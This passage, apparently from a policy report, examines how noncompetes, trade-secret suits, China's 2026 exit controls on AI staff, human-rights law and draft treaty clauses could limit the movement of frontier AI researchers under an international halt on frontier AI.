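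Suppose that each year 100 inventors change employers within a state and five leave for places that don't enforce noncompetes. If enforcement cuts local moves by 8 per cent and doubles departures, 92 inventors move locally and ten leave. The state's companies together lose 102 inventors instead of 105, but the state loses twice as many as before. Local limits on AI researchers could likewise reduce moves between domestic companies while pushing some of the best researchers across a border.

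Marx and colleagues studied a single country partly because visas, language and culture complicate international moves. Those barriers would probably make the effect smaller between countries, but they would matter least to a researcher thinking of going home. For example, a Chinese citizen in London who must wait a year before joining another British laboratory needs no visa to take a job in Shanghai.

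The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to make someone relocate. Marx and colleagues met an engineer in New York whose former employer had threatened him verbally but never sued. His new employer moved the job to its California office.

### Files taken and knowledge remembered

In the best-known criminal case involving an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software in its AI data centres. He began in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to the indictment, he pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

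In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

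Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding received one day less than a year, plus two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A sentence of that length may not deter someone offered a fortune by a foreign company.

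A civil court can act much faster. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegations that Li quit three days after he finished selling about $7 million in shares, and later admitted in writing that he had taken secrets. Within days a judge ordered him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from any generative AI role at a competitor until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had any of its files. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

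The order's ban on working for a competitor would have ended once xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. That part of the order would then have let Li join a rival with everything he remembered, subject to his duty of confidentiality.

xAI also sued OpenAI, after eight of its staff had moved there in quick succession. It alleged that Li had given a presentation during recruitment, and that his slides covered xAI's training recipes, which methods had worked best and what problems the company had met. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in the same court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She did not decide what Li had revealed. She held that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, and that xAI had given no good reason to infer that the interviewers knew they were hearing trade secrets. Even if they had known,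 passively receiving a secret would not have been enough to make OpenAI liable.

Trade-secret law covers secrets that people remember, but companies struggle to prove that anyone has used them. Some American states let a judge block an employee from taking a new job if they would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. California rejects this idea because it would in effect restore noncompetes, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The firm also points out that even developers cannot fully explain how their models work, so an outsider can hardly show that one stolen method produced a particular ability.

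A rival's fast progress is sometimes evidence that it used stolen trade secrets. In a 2019 case that Beck Reed Riden describes, a court temporarily restrained a self-driving car company after an expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after a key employee left his old firm. Inspectors could reason the same way about a state that suddenly trained a model far better than its known methods allowed. But unlike the car company, a state attempting a secret breakout would not show its work in public.

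### What a year's wait is worth

Waiting periods avoid the problem of proof by letting secrets go out of date. Suppose a researcher's secrets lose half their value every six months. After *t* months, the share of that value left is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/6, so a twelve-month wait leaves a quarter. The table also gives the share left if the value halves only once a year.

| Length of wait | Left if value halves every six months | Left if value halves every year |
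|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the limit Britain considered) | 71% | 84% |
| 6 months | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months (the longest reported at DeepMind) | 25% | 50% |
| 24 months (the legal maximum in China) | 6% | 25% |

Nobody has measured how quickly AI research secrets lose their value. Nolan reports that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers, which suggests that it expected them to lose much of their competitive value in that time. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research, secrets might halve in value every three months, leaving only about 6 per cent after a year's wait.

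The calculation holds only if somebody keeps improving on the old methods, so it would not apply under a worldwide halt. It also requires that the researcher learn nothing new and pass nothing on while waiting, but a person on paid leave can still talk to former or future colleagues.

Some know-how hardly fades. Judgement about which experiments deserve a large share of the chips should stay useful through several generations of models, as should knowledge of which former colleagues are worth hiring. Knowing that an experiment failed is useful until other people repeat the experiment or a new method makes it irrelevant. If half of a recruit's value lies in such lasting knowledge and half in secrets that lose half their value every six months, about 63 per cent of the total remains after a year's wait.

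## Exit controls: China's 2026 limits on AI staff leaving

Exit controls go further than noncompetes, which can delay a researcher's next job but don't stop them from leaving the country. In 2026 China extended exit controls to AI staff at private companies, partly through a published regulation and partly through instructions known only from press reports. China was trying to catch up with the United States and wanted to keep its know-how at home, but a state that had promised to forgo frontier AI might want the same controls.

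### What officials reportedly told AI staff

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), the requirement applied to people doing advanced AI work whom the state considered strategically important.

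According to a second Bloomberg report on 28 September, summarized in *怕都跑去美國* (黃, 2026), officials had told some AI and semiconductor executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The rule was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all restricted staff.

Sing Tao's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控* (2026) quotes an executive at a Chinese AI chip firm as saying that he and other staff with access to secrets had faced travel limits for several years, even for trips to Hong Kong. According to the article, his wife and children could still travel, and children could go abroad to study. The practice therefore seems to be older than the reports about it and to vary between companies.

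### What the regulation allows

On 31 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation on exit and entry that took effect on 15 September. Article 4, printed in full in Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), sets out when officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving.

| Reason for the ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
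| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A national ministry or the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national authority | None given |

The ground for an exit ban in the last row poses the greatest risk to AI staff. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the key phrase as "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The regulation defines neither kind of security. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so might affect national security. Since every ban on this ground concerns security, that exception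 could apply often.

Lawyers disagree about how far the technology clause reaches. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argues that officials need an actual violation and cannot stop someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises on export controls, reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk (*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》*, 2026).

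The wording supports Song and Guan, but the disagreement may matter little in practice. China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets ministries stop any citizen whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests, even without a violation. CISTEC mentions reports that in March 2026, months before the regulation, China barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving. Manus is a Singapore AI company with Chinese roots that Meta was trying to buy for $2 billion. China blocked the deal in April.

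The approvals Bloomberg described do not follow from Article 4, because they apply to people who have broken no rule and Article 4 does not mention relatives. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal approval process from a formal ban that border officers enforce. Another possible basis is China's law on state secrets, which requires people who handle them to get permission before going abroad and restricts their travel for a period after they leave the job. An engineer whose employer or ministry has classified their work could be subject to that law without being on a list of banned travellers.

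### Aims and objections

The National Immigration Administration told the state-run Global Times that the regulation was meant to make lawful travel easier and would not affect tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). The newspaper also pointed out that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security, and that Australia has a similar power. The comparison is reasonable for a ban that follows an individual violation, but not for the reported approval requirement, because neither country makes engineers at private AI companies ask the government for permission before they go on holiday abroad.

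Critics objected mainly to the rules' vagueness. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn how China used its "wide remit" only once there were cases. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reprint of a Globe and Mail article, reports that the rules also alarmed foreign businesses. People under exit bans often find out only when they try to leave. The campaign group Safeguard Defenders, cited in the article, counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in the previous year, ten times as many as five years earlier. Those verdicts come from court cases of all kinds, so they are evidence that exit bans have become routine in China but don't indicate how many AI staff are under one.

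Even a narrow rule can make employers cautious enough to screen departures for the government. Song and Guan insist that the regulation does not aim to restrict people's movement, yet they advise technology companies to keep written records before key staff travel, set limits on what they may discuss, and conduct a legal review before anyone joins a foreign competitor.

### Knowledge as an export

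The technology clause depends on what counts as breaking an export rule, and Chinese rules increasingly cover teaching as well as shipments. Outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders" in connection with prohibited exports, along with technical guidance and training, as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Song and Guan tell companies to consider whether even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology.

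In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas and exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. It would affect researchers indirectly, because it lists technologies rather than types of worker. Taking an unpublished method on the list to a foreign company without permission could be the violation that Article 4 requires. Explaining a published method would be allowed, much as it is under the American deemed-export rule.

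The effect would depend largely on how the final version defined an export. China's October 2025 controls on rare-earth technology, which it suspended a month later, expressly counted teaching, consulting and taking a job as ways to export it. Under the same definition, an AI researcher might need a licence to do ordinary work for a foreign employer.

### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The restriction must also be consistent with the other rights in the Covenant.

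China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it as a treaty obligation. Under the law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's basic purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but that duty is too general to settle whether a particular exit ban is lawful. The United States, Britain and Canada have ratified the Covenant, so if one of them promised to forgo frontier AI and wanted to keep its researchers at home, it would have to meet Article 12's full test.

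The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, explained in 1999 that a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve its aim, and that the law must not give officials unlimited discretion. In an example close to the Chinese case, the Committee said a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. By this standard, a fixed-length ban on someone who had illegally exported technology might be acceptable. A requirement that applied to everyone in a certain job would be much harder to defend, and one that applied to an engineer's children harder still, because they hold no secrets.

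The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2006 in *Bartik v. Russia*. Russia had refused a passport to a former rocket engineer who wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court found that the refusal violated his right to leave, partly because he could have passed on secrets without travelling or meeting anyone.

This argument is strong for AI methods that a researcher can explain in a video call but weaker for tacit knowledge, which people learn mainly by working together. Exit controls may therefore be better at keeping skills in a country than secrets, although governments usually justify them as a way to protect secrets.

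### The Soviet tax on graduates

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education. The fee rose with the level of the degree and, for some, equaled many years' pay. The government presented the fee as repayment for free schooling, but most of those affected were Jews hoping to move to Israel, and the fee threatened to make emigration impossible for scientists and engineers.

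The United States responded by linking emigration to trade. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariff rates and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal fee for it. The Soviet Union wanted a trade deal and stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still debating the proposal. The amendment became law in January 1975, and the Soviet Union pulled out of the trade agreement that month.

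The threat seems to have worked against the tax, but the law's effect on emigration is less clear. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973, 13,000 in 1975, 51,000 in 1979 and fewer than 1,000 in 1984. The law did not change over those years, so relations between the two governments probably mattered more. The Soviet Union also kept refusing exit visas to people with past access to secrets, sometimes for a decade or more. That practice resembles China's approvals more closely than the tax does.

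Milder versions of the idea exist in democracies. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Alexander Yen rejects Chinese-style controls but suggests that governments could ask for cooling-off periods or repayment where the public pays to train strategic talent. A researcher who accepts such terms with a grant at least has a choice, unlike Soviet graduates, who were billed only when they asked to leave.

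In the 1970s the United States wanted the Soviet Union to let its scientists emigrate. An agreement on AI could reverse that position. If the United States and China both promised to forgo frontier AI while a third country kept developing it, the United States might want China to keep its AI experts from leaving.

### Exit controls in a forgoing state

If China gave up frontier AI and, without exit controls, a tenth of the 544 people credited on the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot models emigrated in the first year, about 54 people would leave. They would add only 2.5 per cent to the 2,164 names on the Google, Meta and OpenAI lists. But if they all went to a newcomer with chips and few experts, it would gain a group more than a quarter the size of the one DeepSeek credited on V3. Exit controls would therefore help most when a state still pursuing frontier AI was short of people.

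Keeping those 54 at home would also make a breakout easier. In China the effect would be modest, because 490 of their colleagues would be there anyway. But a smaller forgoing state with only 60 such experts might lose most of its ability to resume the work if 54 of them left, and exit controls would prevent that loss. If a state kept all its experts in the country while they did no frontier work, other governments might suspect that it was preparing to restart.

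The researchers most eager to leave may also be the least willing to join a secret project and the most willing to expose one. If they cannot cross the border, they cannot take up an offer of asylum abroad. Controls on families can silence even those who do travel, because an engineer at a conference in Singapore will hesitate to talk to inspectors if her husband and son need the government's permission to follow her. Inspectors would have an easier time tracking researchers who stay in the country, but only if the government gave them names and let them interview people in private.

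Time limits would reduce some of these harms. Many secrets would go out of date during a ban of a year or so, as they would during a long noncompete, because research would continue elsewhere. After a worldwide halt, a ban would have to last indefinitely to keep old secrets in the country, and indefinite bans are the hardest to justify under Article 12.

People will also plan their careers around exit controls. According to Bloomberg, as summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), ambitious Chinese specialists might have to choose early in their careers between staying and going abroad. Some would leave before they knew anything worth restricting. Others already abroad might decide not to return, whatever pay or research budget China offered, because they might not be able to leave again. Fewer returnees would bring a forgoing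 state less current know-how from continuing states, which would help it keep its promise.

### What would show an effect

It is too early to measure any of this, because by early December 2026 the regulation had been in force for less than three months and the first report about AI staff was about six months old. One known case suggests gaps in the controls. Yao Xingchen left Tencent for an American start-up in July, two months after that report. He may have had permission or already been abroad, or the controls may not have applied to him.

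A good study would start, as Sheehan and Zhuang did, from a fixed list of people, such as everyone credited on a Chinese frontier model before May 2026. It would record where they worked each year and compare them with Chinese researchers in fields without travel limits, because changes in American visa rules could also reduce departures. Few people would leave in any one year, so the study would need several years of data or a longer list. If 2 per cent of the 544 used to leave each year and the controls halved that, departures would fall from about 11 to five, and a difference of that size between two years would arise by chance about one time in five.

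Other signs could appear sooner. Conference organizers know which authors attend in person and which send a colleague or present by video. Universities abroad could report whether more Chinese students apply straight after their first degree, and surveys of Chinese doctoral students could ask whether fear of being unable to leave again affects their plans to return. The Chinese government has the most useful figures, which are how many requests it has received and refused, but it does not publish exit bans.

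## Proposed treaty clauses on researchers

China imposed its exit controls alone, but an agreement between states would need rules on researchers that all parties could accept and verify. Researchers outside government have published draft agreements, but no state has adopted one. The drafts show what a treaty could include, but not whether it would work. Scher and colleagues make the same point about the older treaties they borrow from, which show that states can put a measure into practice but not that it will achieve its aim.

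A draft treaty by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley covers researchers in unusual detail. The institute's leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Much of the later work on enforcing a ban on superintelligence also comes from the institute, so it is not independent support for the draft.

### What the draft would ban

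The draft limits the total computation in a training run to 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times the maximum for a training run. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses that need more study.

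Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Continued research would make these limits obsolete. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances like the Transformer and about methods outside machine learning that might need far fewer chips.

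Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, better AI chips, and better ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

Whether an engineer has to change jobs depends on the wording. The draft restricts only improvements that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. Another version, published as *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also covers training methods that make AI more efficient to deploy or use. Work on a training method that made a chatbot 10 per cent cheaper to run would probably be allowed under the first version but might be restricted under the second.

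In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could also change the boundary immediately for 30 days, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Researchers doing permitted work would know that it could become illegal overnight, which would give them a reason to look for jobs in a country that has not joined.

### When the work crosses borders

Article VIII requires each state to prevent prohibited research within its jurisdiction. It also forbids states from helping such research anywhere, including by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it, or by providing chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop its part of the work, even though the rest happened elsewhere.

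The draft is less clear about a researcher who emigrates. "Jurisdiction" usually means territory, but states can also make laws that bind their citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrow other provisions, requires each party to apply its criminal law to its citizens anywhere in the world. Article VIII of the draft has no such clause, so a state could argue that it has no further duty once a researcher has left. Adding the chemical weapons rule would cover citizens, but not foreigners who had worked in the state and gone home.

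The draft's withdrawal clause also doesn't cover researchers. A state that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It would keep its researchers, who could resume the work if it got new chips. Finke recommends only four months' notice, so that members could respond in time if an outsider started building a large data centre.

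### Interviews, auditors and asylum

Under Article IX, each state would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. The article also suggests three international checks: interviews with people who used to do restricted research, monitoring of where they work, and permanent auditors in high-risk organizations. The United States and China would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. An official from the researcher's home state could supervise an interview to prevent misconduct, but the researcher might then be afraid to report a violation they had seen at home.

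The choice of interviewers assumes that both countries have stopped frontier work. If the United States were continuing, its officials would be interviewing experts whom American companies wanted to hire. An agreement under which only some states gave up frontier AI would need interviewers from those states.

The precedent for monitoring employment is the Moscow centre for former Soviet weapons scientists. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that tracking and interviews would work less well if researchers moved to states that were hard to monitor or refused to cooperate. If the most influential researchers were the most likely to leave, as in Michigan, inspectors would lose track of the people they most wanted to interview.

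Article X would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their family. They could report despite a confidentiality agreement, and a state could not retaliate by cancelling their visa or restricting their travel. States in the treaty would have to offer them asylum and arrange safe transit. American law already lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors and family members a year. The 1951 Refugee Convention might need a supplement, because it protects people from persecution only on certain grounds, and exposing an AI project is not clearly one of them.

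A state could use existing exit controls to avoid these protections. If it had restricted travel for everyone in the field years earlier, it could argue that it was not retaliating against a particular whistleblower. A stronger clause would require states to let whistleblowers and their families leave even if such controls are in place.

### Checking on people

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on research. Eight would help find or prevent secret projects, 12 apply to known organizations, five apply to known chips, and three would limit the spread of capable models and methods. The table covers the main ones that concern people, with the precedents Scher gives and the biggest drawback of each.

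| Method | Precedent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | The US securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 | Governments may think others are paying their citizens to defect |
| Intelligence work on known experts | Arms treaties that allow each side to monitor the other | Spying on researchers and people close to them |
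| Interviews | Chemical weapons inspectors can interview staff | Officials may put pressure on researchers |
| International search warrants | Short-notice chemical weapons inspections, which no state has yet used | Both sides must trust the judge |
| Lie detectors | The CIA and the National Security Agency test their staff | Scientists have not established that they are reliable |
| Sting operations | Police use them against drug dealers and terrorists | Researchers may come to distrust real job offers |
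| Resident auditors | US nuclear power plants have had full-time inspectors since 1978 | Outsiders may see trade secrets |
| Monitored computers and secure offices | Classified government work | Researchers lose much of their privacy |
| Signed statements from several employees | Executives must certify their company's accounts | Cheap, but ineffective against a skilled violator |
| Review of research plans and papers | Ethics boards and nuclear secrecy laws | It is hard to predict where research will lead |

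Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find secret projects, and both could start quickly. For known organizations, Scher prefers automated reviews of code, which could report a violation without showing a company's secrets to human inspectors.

An unreliable lie detector can flag far more innocent people than violators. Suppose a test caught 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of everyone else. If ten of the estimated 5,000 technical staff at top companies were breaking the rules, the test would flag eight of them and 499 innocent people. Scher would use a bad result only as a reason to investigate further, but that would still put hundreds of people under suspicion, and some of the foreigners among them might decide to go home.

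None of the 28 methods limits where researchers may live or which foreign companies they may work for. Scher expects the threat of prison, social stigma and the loss of investment to discourage most people, and therefore guesses that frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. For 5,000 people, that is equivalent to 50 to 500 working full time. They might achieve little if they were scattered around the world, but a state that gathered 500 of them would have more than twice as many people as DeepSeek credited on V3. The guess fits a worldwide ban much better than a partial one, which would leave researchers somewhere to work legally.

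Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or wider surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that letting a private company build superintelligence could give a few people far more power. That argument will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. It also doesn't address the risk to individual researchers, because a government that keeps a list of AI experts for inspectors could use it to stop them at the border.

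### Rival approaches

The best argument for banning frontier research everywhere is that researchers would gain nothing by moving. A Chinese engineer in Toronto could go home, but would face the same ban there. The main objection is that a single state with chips could defeat the ban by staying out. That state could recruit more easily the better the ban worked elsewhere, because it would be the only place where people could legally do the work.

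Governments could instead pay researchers to do permitted work, which would keep many of them where inspectors could find them without forcing anyone to stay. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends that companies prepare early by paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value if frontier work stopped, instead of in shares of future profits, and that they offer unhappy employees paid leave during a pause. Someone whose savings depend on the next model has a strong reason to oppose a halt or to leave. The main objection to paying people to stay is that the state keeps the skills it would need for a breakout. Grants to Soviet scientists did not raise this problem, because Russia was allowed to keep its nuclear weapons.

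A third approach would draw the best researchers into one continuing state, probably the United States, by combining easier visas with strict security. If that state got far enough ahead, it could slow down alone without being overtaken or having to trust others to keep a treaty. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long pause would require a much larger lead. The United States could start by raising the cap that limits each country to about 7 per cent of employment-based green cards.

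The obvious objection is that the foreign recruits would speed up the work the state was supposed to slow, and nothing would oblige the state to slow down later. Recruitment would also do little to weaken China, which has many home-grown experts. If the state did slow down, many foreign researchers would lose their frontier jobs and could take the newest methods home.

The last approach is to control chips instead of researchers. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relies mainly on a limit on compute. Such a treaty would not need surveillance of researchers, exit bans or a legal definition of dangerous research. If the largest algorithmic gains come from methods that help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, limits on compute may also substantially slow research on algorithms.

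But researchers would adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-lasting limit on compute, they might find ways to make ever better use of small training runs. Past trends don't show how far this would go, because leading developers have had little reason to look for such methods. A cap on training also would not limit the compute used to run a finished model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that using more of it can make the model riskier. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the higher rate, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 within 14 months.

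Another way to leave researchers free to move is to make AI companies' methods public. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights". Researchers who changed countries would then take their skill with them, but no secret methods. However, states outside the deal could also read the methods, so the deal would depend even more on controlling chips.

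### A forgoing state with 300 researchers

Suppose Canada, France and Norway have promised to forgo frontier AI under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but the United States has not joined and continues to develop it. Canada has 300 frontier researchers, half of them foreign citizens. After the promise, 200 stay in Canada and take permitted jobs. Sixty of the foreign citizens go home, 30 to France and 30 to the United States. The other 40 stay in Toronto but work remotely for a Californian company, using chips in Norway.

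Canada would have to track the 200 researchers and stop any who did restricted research. Some of the foreign researchers might have work permits tied to jobs the ban had abolished. Unless Canada changed those permits, it would expel people whom inspectors wanted to monitor.

Canada would be in breach if it let the 40 remote workers continue, and Norway would be in breach if it kept hosting the work. The United States would not be in breach, because it had not joined the treaty. If it did join, it would also have to stop the company from funding and supervising the research. A government that had banned the work and acted as soon as it found out would have a reasonable defence, but the draft requires states to "prevent" prohibited research without specifying how much effort is enough.

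France would be responsible for the 30 people who returned there. The 30 Americans could resume frontier work legally, and no state would be in breach.

The table applies each rival approach as if it were the only rule. In the first row, the United States has joined the ban.

| Approach | The 200 who stay | The 60 who go home | The 40 remote workers | State in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the work everywhere | Permitted work, with checks | Face the same ban in France and the United States | Must stop | Any state that lets its part of the work continue |
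| Pay for permitted work | Canada pays them | Canada can only try to outbid foreign employers | Lose their Canadian pay | None |
| Draw talent to the United States | Get American job offers | The Americans are welcome, and the French get offers too | Get offers to move to California | None |
| Control only chips | Free to do any research | Free to do any research | Free to continue within the compute limit | Norway, if its chips exceed the limit |

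Paying each of the 200 researchers $500,000 a year would cost Canada $100 million annually. It would have to pay the foreigners as well as its own citizens, because excluding the foreigners would give them another reason to leave.

If controls covered only chips, the 40 could keep improving an American company's methods from Toronto without Canada breaking any rule. A worldwide ban would stop them, and it is the only one of the four approaches that would make it illegal for the 30 Americans to resume frontier work at home. If the United States did not join, Canada could keep the 30 from that work only by persuading them to stay or by stopping them from leaving. Under the covenant that protects the right to leave, Canada would struggle to justify holding foreign citizens who had broken no law.
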